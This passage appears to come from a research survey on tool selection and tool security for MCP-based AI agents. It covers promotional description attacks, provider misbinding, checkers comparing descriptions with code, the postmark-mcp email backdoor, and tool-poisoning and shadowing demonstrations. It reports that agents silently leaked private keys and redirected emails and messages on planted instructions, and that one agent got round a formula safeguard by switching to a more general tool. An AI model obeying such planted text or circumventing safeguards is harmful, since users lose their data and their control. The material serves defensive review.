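The edits did not make the agents worse at their tasks, because the tools were identical copies. GPT-4.1 completed about 80% of the tasks correctly with or without the edits. The experiment therefore shows how easily a supplier can get agents to choose its tool, but it did not test whether praise can also get them to choose a worse one.

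### Automated rewriting, and neutral paraphrase as a defense

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates the rewriting of a tool's name and description so that models choose it more often. One model rewrites the text, and a second model chooses among five equivalent tools for each of 100 requests. The first model then uses the tool's share of those choices to improve the wording, for up to ten rounds. The method needs no access to the second model's internals.

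As a defense, the model rewrote every description in an objective style before choosing a tool. The table shows the promoted tool's share before and after the rewriting. It also covers a simpler attack, a fixed promotional ending based on the sentences that Faghih and colleagues tested.

| Model | No promotion | Automated, original text | Automated, paraphrased | Fixed ending, original text | Fixed ending, paraphrased |
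|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 18.9% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 38.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 61.2% | 32.7% |

Paraphrasing removed 68% to 97% of the fixed ending's gain, but only 19% to 62% of the gain from automated rewriting. After paraphrasing, DeepSeek chose the tool with the automatically rewritten description 48.6% of the time, down from 81.6% but still more than twice an even share. The figures for automated rewriting slightly overstate the attack's effect because they use the best of the ten rounds.

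The automated version probably survived better for two reasons. The defense rewrote descriptions but not names, and a name like "BestWeather" already promotes the tool. The attacking model also had instructions to work its bias into factual claims, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. When the attacker could practice against the paraphrasing model, the promoted tool recovered part of its lost share, reaching 59.7% with DeepSeek.

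Filtering out suspicious text was less promising. Sneh and colleagues measured how predictable the descriptions were to a language model, a common test for odd or machine-made attack strings. The scores for promotional and ordinary descriptions overlapped almost completely, as one would expect when the marketing copy is fluent.

A host can still paraphrase tool descriptions to reduce crude advertising, but it should check each paraphrase against the original. A paraphrase that drops the warning "deletes local files" along with the claim "most trusted" would leave the user worse off.

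### Do newer models still fall for it?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) repeated the basic test on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The model had to call one of two tools. Adding four kinds of praise to one tool's listing raised that tool's share of calls by 43 percentage points for mini and 44 for nano. Being listed first raised a tool's share by about 72 points when the two listings were identical.

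A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, was about as effective as a single superlative like "world-class" at getting agents to choose a tool. Suppliers therefore have little commercial reason to write claims that can be verified.

Wang also tested tools that couldn't do the job. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But in a later breakdown of the results, praise raised the rate at which nano chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. For a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool limited to 5 MB over one limited to 2 GB in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Both models are small and cheap, and nano clearly had trouble with the numbers even without praise.

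In an exploratory comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the sales-heavy listing in 68% of trials, compared with 95% for the older DeepSeek-V3. Claude did not respond to any of the four kinds of praise when each was used alone. It also favored the second tool in the list, while the other models favored the first.

Wang compared several remedies. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A warning in the system prompt had a clear effect only on Claude, at 12 points. Listing limits in structured fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Plain prose without praise raised them to 84%, so people writing descriptions can get most of that gain by deleting the praise.

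#### The schema as part of the wording

Faghih et al. and Sneh et al. kept the input schema fixed. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) varied the server name, tool name, description and input schema one at a time. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

Changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effect. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was called `to` or `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When that field was called `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35% to 51%. The requests didn't contain the word "receiver" either, so word matching can't fully explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that `recipient_id` seems to call for an internal identifier, while the user has supplied an email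 address.

The models also tended to prefer separate fields to a single object that bundles them. Descriptions that explained parameters or return values helped too. Of the 30 estimates, 21 showed a clear effect, all in favor of the fuller description. Names had weaker and less consistent effects.

This seems to contradict Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that parameters mattered least. But they scrambled the parameters' descriptions, while Li, Qiao and Gao changed the parameters' names and structure. The models may also differ, since the earlier perturbation tests used GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

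Some of this sensitivity is useful. When a request included a person to copy in, all five models chose the only tool with a field for copied recipients, even when it came second in the list. Schema differences can also affect whether the agent finishes the job. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same actions with up to 32 different sets of tool definitions, and success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the set.

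A reviewer comparing two versions of a description should therefore use the same schema for both. A supplier whose tool gets few calls should check the tool's field names before adding adjectives to the description.

### Tools with the same or similar names

Different servers often use the same tool name. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) reports that, across 1,470 working servers, 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` appeared on 11 each. Many other tools had similar names, such as `web_search`, `websearch`, `search_web` and `google_search`.

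Hosts handle identical tool names differently. OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error, while Claude Code puts an identifier in front of each name. Neither approach helps the model decide which of two similar tools the user meant.

Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for situations where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when combined. In its example, an agent can work with GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. Switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them on the command line, so an agent that uses both can edit the wrong version of the code.

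The greater danger is that a tool's name leads the model to send a request meant for one provider to another provider's tool. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) call this "tool-provider misbinding" in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. They connected an agent to two servers. One was legitimate, and its tool fetched a dataset and stored it. An attacker controlled the other, but could change only the definition of that server's tool.

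They tested 12 combinations of name, description and schema, running each 50 times per model with 10 differently worded requests. For five of the combinations, the table gives the share of trials in which the model called the attacker's tool.

| Attacker's definition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, incompatible schema | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
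| Same name, copied description, incompatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different name, copied description, compatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Same name, copied description, compatible schema | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, claims of official approval, compatible schema | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

A shared name alone rarely misled the models. They tended to choose the wrong provider when the name, description and schema all matched, and sometimes did so without a matching name if the description claimed official approval. With the name and description already copied, making the schema compatible raised the average rate of choosing the wrong provider from 0% to 78%.

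A model with no preference between two identical definitions should pick each about half the time, so the attacker's 100% figures probably reflect the order of the list or some label on the server. A different arrangement might have favored the legitimate tool, but only by luck, since nothing in the matching fields identifies the provider. Three of the models called the attacker's tool every time, even though half the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

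Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user to clarify in the remaining 94% of those trials. Asking is safer than silently choosing the wrong tool, but it only works if the user can tell the servers apart. A dialog showing two tools with the same name and description wouldn't help. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that hosts tie each tool to a verified provider, for example with signed definitions and stable identifiers. Until a host does this, an administrator can reduce the risk by not connecting two servers that offer the same function.

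### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can test whether a model chooses a tool because of the facts in its description or because of the adjectives. A small script can keep the tools fixed, vary the wording and count how often the model chooses each one.

1. Make a second version of the supplier's description that has the same facts but no praise, and no urging to call the tool. Leave the name and schema alone.
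2. Choose another tool that does the same job, and keep its definition unchanged throughout.
3. Write about 50 requests in the words of ordinary users, without mentioning either tool's name. Vary the amount of detail.
4. Replace the code behind both tools with a dummy that records the call and does nothing. Otherwise a test of `sync_notes` could delete real notes.
5. With each version of the description, run every request twice, once in each order, starting a new session each time.
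6. Count the calls to each tool, and the cases in which the model called neither. Keep separate counts for each order.

Here are invented results for `sync_notes` against another sync tool:

| Description of `sync_notes` | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 52 of 100 |
| With praise | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 83 of 100 |

Praise in the description raised the tool's share by 31 points. With 100 trials per version, a difference of less than about 14 points could be chance, so this one is probably real. The reviewer can ask the supplier to remove the praise, or have the host use the neutral text.

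The separate counts are necessary because a model that always picks the first tool gives each tool half of the calls, so the totals alone would make the two look equally good. In some of Li, Qiao and Gao's comparisons, Qwen3.7-Plus always chose by position, so they couldn't measure the effect of the wording.

The test should use the same model and settings as the host, and the reviewer should repeat it when the model changes. Providers can change a model without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues had to rerun their DeepSeek experiments because the provider had updated the model at the same address.

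Adding some requests for which the tool is the wrong choice is also useful. For `sync_notes`, these could be requests for a backup, with `copy_notes` as the alternative. If the model picks `sync_notes` for 14 of 20 such requests when the description is "Sync notes.", but for only 2 when the description mentions the deletions, the supplier has lost only 12 calls that the tool should never have received.

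## Checking a description against what the tool does

A clear description can still be false, so someone has to compare it with the code or watch the tool run. Shi and colleagues defined this comparison so that a program could make it, then ran it on thousands of published tools.

### A definition of inconsistency

The definition treats a tool as a pair. D is everything the model can read about the tool, including its name and input schema, and C is the code. DCI stands for description-code inconsistency:

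```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is the set of effects it has on its surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. "Claim" marks what D states or implies, and "act" marks what C does. A tool is inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ, or if it has any effect that the definition doesn't declare.

The second condition requires only that the declared effects include every actual effect, so a supplier who warns about a deletion that never happens still meets it. That seems right for a reviewer, because a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one. `sync_notes` is inconsistent because it fails this second condition.

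Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four for function and three for effects, and illustrate all seven with a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name." | Searches cloud storage as well and merges the results |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
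| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files." | Searches for files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Builds an index of the entire disk before searching |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | Gives every user of the computer full access to the folder, then searches |
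| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

Functions and effects can be hard to separate. Searching the cloud counts as a function here and uploading the search term counts as an effect, but a cloud search has to upload the search term. So the subtypes are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a precise classification.

### Cases from real servers

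One real tool is described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." OCR is software that reads text from images. The tool's code uploads the PDF to an external service for conversion. Shi and colleagues classify this as both an overclaim and a data leak. The supplier could object that "local" refers to the file, not to where it is converted, but the description would still omit the upload, which someone converting a signed contract would want to know about.

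Another tool submits orders to MAX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, "a confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution," but the code contains no such prompt and submits the order immediately. This may be worse than saying nothing about approval, because the false statement gives a model less reason to ask the user before calling the tool.

Other cases include:

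- A tool that "safely" runs queries on a salary database, but executes any database command it receives and saves the changes.
- A tool that claims to echo a message, but adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply.
- A tool that claims to give local weather forecasts, but looks up exchange rates.

The last of these would probably annoy the user once and then go unused. But the salary tool could work well for months before an agent sends it a command that changes the data.

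### How DCIChecker compares text and code

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find such cases without running the tools. It works in five steps.

1. **Extract the description.** The program looks for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python. In one of them, the software kit automatically uses the function's docstring, a comment at the top of the function, as the tool's description.
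2. **Gather the code.** Starting from the tool's own function, the program follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It skips routine utilities, such as those for mathematics. It also lists sensitive operations, including network requests and file deletions, with any fixed values such as web addresses.
3. **Ask about consistency.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the description, the code and the seven subtypes, with instructions to find faithful descriptions.
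4. **Ask about inconsistency.** The same model receives the same material, with instructions to find deviations.
5. **Arbitrate.** If both answers give the same label, the program accepts it. Otherwise, a third prompt presents both sets of reasons, and the model decides which has better support. This also happens when both answers report an inconsistency but name different subtypes.

For `sync_notes`, the third step might produce the answer that the code does sync notes, and the fourth might point to `delete_local`. The arbitrating prompt tells the model to separate real violations from trivial complaints, so the outcome would depend on whether the model treats the deletion as an ordinary part of syncing.

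Two researchers checked 400 real tools by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and found 197 whose descriptions were inconsistent with what the tools did. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Shi and colleagues report.

| Method | Inconsistent tools found, of 197 | False alarms among 203 consistent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency question only | 93 | 4 |
| Inconsistency question only | 197 | 53 |
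| Both questions, with arbitration | 192 | 8 |

The model missed more than half of the problems when asked only whether the description was consistent with the code. A reviewer who pastes a description and its code into a chatbot should therefore ask both whether they are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the reviewer can check the lines of code that each one cites.

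The program doesn't follow calls into external libraries, which made up 43.3% of the calls at the third level. It also can't determine what a setting will contain when the tool runs, so if a configuration file sets an upload's destination, the program can detect the upload but not the recipient.

### What DCIChecker found

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, perhaps because their developers didn't know that the kit takes it from the docstring. The other 17,030 had a description and code that DCIChecker could compare.

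The program flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of those it could check and 9.93% of all the tools. A total of 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool. The share of servers is higher because a server usually offers several tools and is counted if any of them is flagged.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Some developers may have described features they planned but never added. The three kinds of undeclared effect together made up 24.8%. That share may be low partly because the program assigned each case only one main subtype, even when the tool had several problems.

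Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the collection but accounted for 60.3% of the cases of inconsistency. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency. Reviewers who find a tool that hides an upload should first check the server's other tools for the same omission.

#### Vague descriptions often pass

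Shi and colleagues also tested DCIChecker on 280 artificial cases, 40 of each subtype. For each case, a model drafted three faulty versions of a consistent tool, and a person chose the best one. DCIChecker caught 38 to 40 cases of every subtype except ambiguous functionality, where it caught 26.

A clean result from DCIChecker doesn't show that a description is informative. If a tool is described as processing files and its code searches files, the code doesn't contradict the description. "Sync notes." could pass for the same reason. Catching such descriptions requires deciding how vague is too vague, which is closer to the text-only review covered earlier than to a comparison with code.

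### A better estimate of what it missed

Recall is the share of real problems that a checker finds. Shi and colleagues report a recall of 97.46%, or 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-checked sample. But they built that sample from 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. In the full collection, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so even if only a small share of them are inconsistent, DCIChecker misses many problems.

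Shi and colleagues don't give a recall figure for the full collection. The estimate below is not theirs, but it uses only their counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools checked by hand | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent tools in the sample | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Estimated inconsistent tools in the collection | 1,831 | 378 |

In the last row, the program found about 1,831 problems (96% of 1,907) and missed about 378 (2.5% of 15,123), for a total of 2,209. Its recall is therefore 1,831 divided by 2,209, or about 83%. The true share of inconsistent tools is 2,209 divided by 17,030, or about 13%, compared with the 11.2% that the program flagged.

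These figures are uncertain because the estimate of missed cases rests on just five tools. If the sample had included eight such tools, the recall estimate would fall to 75%. A standard 95% confidence interval for five cases in 200 runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put recall between 68% and 94% and the share of inconsistent tools between 11.5% and 16%. Checking another thousand unflagged tools by hand would narrow these ranges considerably.

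For someone reviewing a single tool, the rates in the third row are more useful. DCIChecker's flags were correct about 24 times out of 25. A tool that it didn't flag still had roughly a 1 in 40 chance of being inconsistent, so if the tool can send money, its code is still worth reading. These rates apply only to Python servers like the ones in the collection.

### Why MCPDiff's 13% measures something else

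Li and colleagues published a similar comparison in February 2026, four months before the DCIChecker study. Their program, MCPDiff, traces chains of function calls through a server's code. A language model lists the features it finds in each chain and those in the server's documents. MCPDiff converts both lists into vectors, which are rows of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how many of the code's features have a close match in the documents.

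| Features of the code that match the documents | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

Li and colleagues treat the last two groups as substantial mismatches. Together they make up 1,393 of 10,240 servers, or about 13%. The match with the 13% estimated above is a coincidence, because that estimate counts tools rather than servers. Shi and colleagues' figure for servers is 35%.

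Even these two rates for servers aren't comparable. MCPDiff reads repository documents such as the README, the introductory page that developers publish with their code. A person deciding whether to install a server may read that page, but the model normally doesn't. MCPDiff also doesn't count features that the documents claim but the code lacks, which are the most common problem in DCIChecker's results. DCIChecker counts a server if even one tool is inconsistent, while MCPDiff counts it only if the gap is large.

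One of Li and colleagues' cases shows why the choice of document matters. The documentation of `longport-mcp`, a server for a trading service, leaves out the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. Someone who approves the server after reading only the documentation might think it just looks up prices. The model may have more information than that person, because a tool called `submit_order` would appear under that name in its tool list.

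In another case, the code of `mcpx-py`, a kit for building servers, includes an undocumented function called `killtree` that can stop any running program. MCPDiff starts from every function that no other function calls, whether or not the developer registered it as a tool. An agent may therefore be unable to call some of the hidden functions that MCPDiff reports.

Li and colleagues didn't test MCPDiff's accuracy against hand-checked cases. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their sample. On the artificial cases, it caught 38 of 40 data leaks but only 3 of 40 ambiguous descriptions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it includes problems that MCPDiff was designed to ignore. The original program might also perform differently.

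A server's popularity is only weak evidence that its description is accurate. The most severe mismatches affected 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and none of the 19 servers with 10,000 or more. But even at the same 3.5% rate, one would expect fewer than one severe case among 19 servers. Popular servers were also less likely to have documents that matched completely, perhaps because larger projects have more features to document.

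### Whether a mismatch causes harm

The number of mismatches is a poor measure of the damage they cause. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, using agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, then built 49 tasks that each involved one of them. Three models attempted every task with the original skill, with a repaired version and with no skill.

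Repairing the inconsistency raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent saw the skill's contents in nearly all runs, so the difference came from how the models reacted. Haiku followed the faulty instructions and failed in 30% of runs, Qwen in 24% and DeepSeek in 12%. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of the runs where it encountered the problem.

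This suggests that a capable model can often work around an error such as the wrong version number of a library. It is less reassuring about tool servers, because an agent can open a skill's scripts to investigate an error but may not have access to a server's code. Fan and colleagues also mostly left out undocumented features, which they consider usually harmless, and they measured whether the agent completed its task. The PDF converter would do well on that measure because it returns the text the user wanted, and without an error the agent has no reason to investigate the upload.

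A reviewer with limited time should start with mismatches that a successful call would hide, such as uploads, deletions and missing approval steps. Exaggerated claims about a search feature can wait, because users will notice when it doesn't work.

### Writing the description from the code

A host or an administrator could replace the supplier's description instead of checking it. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new description from the code in three stages.

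First, their program collects the code a tool can reach and removes the parts the tool never uses. One tool, `search_arxiv`, calls a helper function that can filter research papers by year, but never passes it a year. A model given the whole helper might wrongly describe the tool as supporting that filter.

Second, a model writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code. Suppliers can put advertising in comments or function names, so the program deletes all comments and shortens names to 20 characters. Another model removes promotional words from the names.

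Third, a model turns the statements in the draft into tasks. An agent performs the tasks with the tool, and another model checks the log to see whether each statement was true. According to one draft, the spreadsheet tool `apply_formula` adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, so the program corrected the description.

#### The evaluation

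Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the suppliers' descriptions and 87.7% with generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The highest rate was 89.9%, with descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have given those descriptions an advantage because they were likely to cover what the tasks required. Even so, the result shows that replacing the suppliers' descriptions doesn't have to make agents less useful.

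Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents. The generated descriptions raised the average cost of running a task by 0.3%.

They can also reveal safeguards that the supplier forgot to mention. `apply_formula` blocks certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't say so. When a task required one, the agent got an error and bypassed the protection by writing the same formula with a more general tool. With the restriction in the description, the model could refuse the task before calling any tool.

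In another test, Ye and colleagues paired each of 12 tools with a weakened copy and generated descriptions for both. The agent chose the copy 18.8% of the time when it lacked one feature and 41.6% of the time when it lacked security checks, close to the 50% expected from random choice. The generated descriptions evidently conveyed what a tool could do better than how safely it did it.

#### The limits

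The method needs the source code, and the current program handles only Python and TypeScript. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random for their evaluation and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account. They also assume the code isn't malicious and leave detecting malicious code to other security software.

The third stage may also remove information that a reviewer needs, because the program discards statements that it can't test by running the tool. A call to `sync_notes` returns only "Notes synced.", so the log might not show that the tool sends a usage count to an analytics service. The final description could then omit a true sentence about the count. Ye and colleagues measured how well agents completed tasks, not how many side effects the descriptions disclosed, so their results don't show how often this happens.

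An administrator can reduce this risk by keeping the draft from the second stage and comparing it with the supplier's text. If the draft mentions an upload and the supplier's description doesn't, the administrator can ask a specific question and cite a line of code.

### When the code is closed

These methods don't work if nobody outside the supplier can read the code. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 18,770 servers in the official registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to the source code. Even when a supplier publishes a remote server's code, a reviewer can't be sure that the supplier is running the same version.

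#### Reasoning from the description alone

Zhang and colleagues built MCPSEC, a program that uses only tool definitions to look for one security risk, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or message, and the instructions reach the model when a tool fetches that content. MCPSEC uses a language model to work out where a tool's data probably comes from and where it goes, then to judge whether an attacker could exploit that path.

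For example, a tool that updates a Slack user group may return the group's description along with the changed name. Someone else could have written instructions in that description. MCPSEC inferred from the tool's definition that such instructions could reach the agent, and the source code supported this inference.

MCPSEC flagged 143 of 177 tools from 20 servers. Zhang and colleagues confirmed a weakness in 95 of the 177 through controlled tests, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those. Its recall of 98.9% is less impressive given that it flagged 81% of all the tools. The other 82 tools aren't necessarily safe, because the researchers couldn't test some of them for ethical or practical reasons.

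Reading the code showed that 35 of the 143 attack scenarios MCPSEC proposed were implausible. In many of these cases, the tool returned only an identifier, a count or a status code, so an attacker's text would never have reached the model. The tool definitions hadn't made clear that the output was this limited.

MCPSEC also assumes that the definition is truthful. It can't find inconsistencies between a tool's description and its code, because it has only the definition, not the code. It can still help a reviewer decide which tools to ask about, for about $1.65 per server. For a remote PDF converter, the reviewer might ask how long the supplier keeps the file and whether another company does the conversion.

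#### Watching test calls

A reviewer who can call a closed tool can at least compare its results with its description. *MCPShield* (2026) automates this comparison before an agent trusts a new server. A model writes mock requests from the tool definitions, without real user data, and the program sends a limited number of them to the server. A model then judges whether each result fits the description. This check would probably catch a weather tool that returns exchange rates.

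Test calls to a remote server wouldn't reveal that a PDF converter keeps a copy of every file, because the caller sees only the reply, which would look the same either way. Some effects do leave traces in the caller's own accounts, so the reviewer should check those accounts too. After testing a calendar tool, for instance, the reviewer can look for events or invitations that nobody requested.

A reviewer can learn more about a closed program if it runs on their own computer. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes running tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The system records the tool's messages, its blocked attempts to open files and, when a network monitor is on, the address of each blocked connection. For `sync_notes`, the record might show attempts to reach both the supplier's cloud and an analytics company. The reviewer would have reason to ask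 about the second address even if they couldn't read the data.

A test run shows only what a tool does under the conditions tested. `sync_notes` deletes a local note only if somebody has deleted it from the cloud. A reviewer who creates three new notes, runs the tool once and finds all three intact might conclude that it never deletes anything. To find the deletion, the reviewer has to test with a note that has been deleted from the cloud, which requires already suspecting the problem.

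A tool can also match its description and still do something it shouldn't. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that a description can truthfully say that a tool prepares local files for upload without specifying which folders it may read. If the tool accepts a path to a folder of passwords, its code still matches the description, but the user never authorized that access. The paper's program, MCP-FSD, therefore runs the tool and tests its file access against a policy inferred for that tool.

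These results apply to the server as it was during the test. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) notes that a server can behave faithfully during vetting and misbehave later. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a partial check that requests the tool list, requests it again after 30 seconds or after a tool call, and reports unannounced changes. It compares the tools' names and schemas, so it can't detect a change in the code behind them.

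### The email tool that copied every message

In September 2025, a developer changed what an email tool in `postmark-mcp` did without changing the tool's definition. `postmark-mcp`, a JavaScript package on the public registry npm, let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. The security company Koi discovered the change and published its account on September 25.

According to Koi, the developer copied legitimate code from Postmark's GitHub repository and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on the developer's own domain. Recipients can't see who received a blind copy, so they had no way to notice.

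Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads, but the copies already on people's computers could keep forwarding email.

#### How many people it affected

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17, so the tool was harmless for two days at most. These dates don't support Koi's account, which describes a tool that had earned developers' trust over months. The tool had fifteen clean versions, but a developer can publish that many in an afternoon, so a package's age is better evidence of a long record than its version number.

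The scale is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed 20% were in active use, which gave an estimate of about 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi presents this as a guess, and it sells software that detects such packages. The Hacker News (2025) put the total at 1,643 downloads. The package was available for only about ten days, so the weekly figure covers most of its existence and isn't a steady rate. Even a few hundred users could have leaked a lot of private information, because agents often send invoices, password resets and internal memos.

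#### Which checks could have found it

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18. The developer registered the `sendEmail` tool with a name and a list of parameters, but no free-text description. The parameters included the recipient, subject and message text. None of them mentioned a blind copy, because the code added the blind-copy address itself. After each call, the tool returned a success message with the recipient and subject, which didn't show the model that a third party was involved either.

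Neither reading the definition nor comparing it between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 would have helped, since Snyk found no notable difference outside the lines that build the email. Shi and colleagues' measurements don't cover this case either. They studied only Python servers and left out tools without descriptions. Snyk recommends its own scanner for tool servers but acknowledges that the scanner looks for planted instructions, while this attack used a backdoor in the code.

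Comparing the code in the two versions would have shown the new line, which contained an unfamiliar email address. A reviewer could also have caught the change by sending a test message through the tool and checking the email logs for extra recipients. Either check had to happen after the update. An administrator can ensure this by pinning the approved version in the host's settings, so that a new version doesn't run until somebody has repeated the check.

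## Instructions planted in tool descriptions: the documented cases

In tool poisoning, the supplier, or somebody who has taken over the supplier's server, plants harmful instructions in the tool's definition, whereas the harm in `postmark-mcp` came from a line of code. The model may carry out the planted instructions with any tools and files the user has given the agent.

### Why a model may obey a description

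The model reads the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the user's request as a single stream of text, separated only by markers. AI companies train their models to give some of these parts more authority than others, but this is only a learned tendency, and a model can still act on a sentence in the wrong part.

A model cannot ignore every instruction in a tool description, because honest descriptions contain them too. The supplier of `sync_notes` might reasonably want the model to call `list_folders` first to find the right path. An attacker can plant an instruction in the same form that requests a file of passwords instead of a path. To tell the two apart, the model has to judge whether the user's task requires that step.

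Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the protocol doesn't help with this judgment. They propose a field that would separate text meant as documentation from text meant as instruction. The field would help only if models reliably ignored commands in text labeled as documentation, since an attacker could give planted text that label.

### Shadowing: harm without a call

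In the simpler form of tool poisoning, the instruction takes effect when the model calls the poisoned tool. Suppose `sync_notes` had an extra text parameter and an instruction to fill it with private data. When the user asks for a sync, the model includes that data in the call, and the supplier's server receives it. The log shows a call to `sync_notes`, so an investigator at least knows which tool to examine.

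In shadowing, the planted text changes how the model uses another server's tool. A trivia tool's description might include a rule about sending email. The model reads that rule whenever it receives the tool's definition, even if nobody asks for trivia. When the user wants to send an email, the model calls the trusted email tool but fills in an address the attacker chose, so the log shows only a call to the trusted tool.

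Running the trivia server in a sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the attack uses the email tool's permissions rather than the trivia server's code or permissions. An administrator who approves a server because it can't reach files or accounts may therefore underestimate the risk.

### April 2025: laboratory demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term "tool poisoning" on April 1, 2025. The security company demonstrated two attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using servers it wrote for the purpose.

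The first used a calculator tool that added two numbers but also had a third parameter for a text note, which addition doesn't need. The tool's description contained instructions to copy two private files into that parameter without telling the user. One file held Cursor's server settings, which often include passwords for other services, and the other was a key for logging in to remote computers. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full contents of the parameters.

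The tool's code only returned the sum, so a search for malicious code would have found nothing. The attacker's server still received the files as part of the call. A careful reader might have wondered why the function never used its third parameter.

In the second demonstration, a case of shadowing, a calculator's description included a false rule about a trusted server's email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient. The agent didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the email tool's inputs.

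Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) describes another laboratory demonstration of shadowing. A trusted server gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account, and the attacker's server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. After the user approved this tool, the attacker's server replaced its harmless description with a poisoned one. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number instead, along with the chat history already in its context, without ever running the fact tool. Because the data left through WhatsApp, a monitor looking for connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably have missed it.

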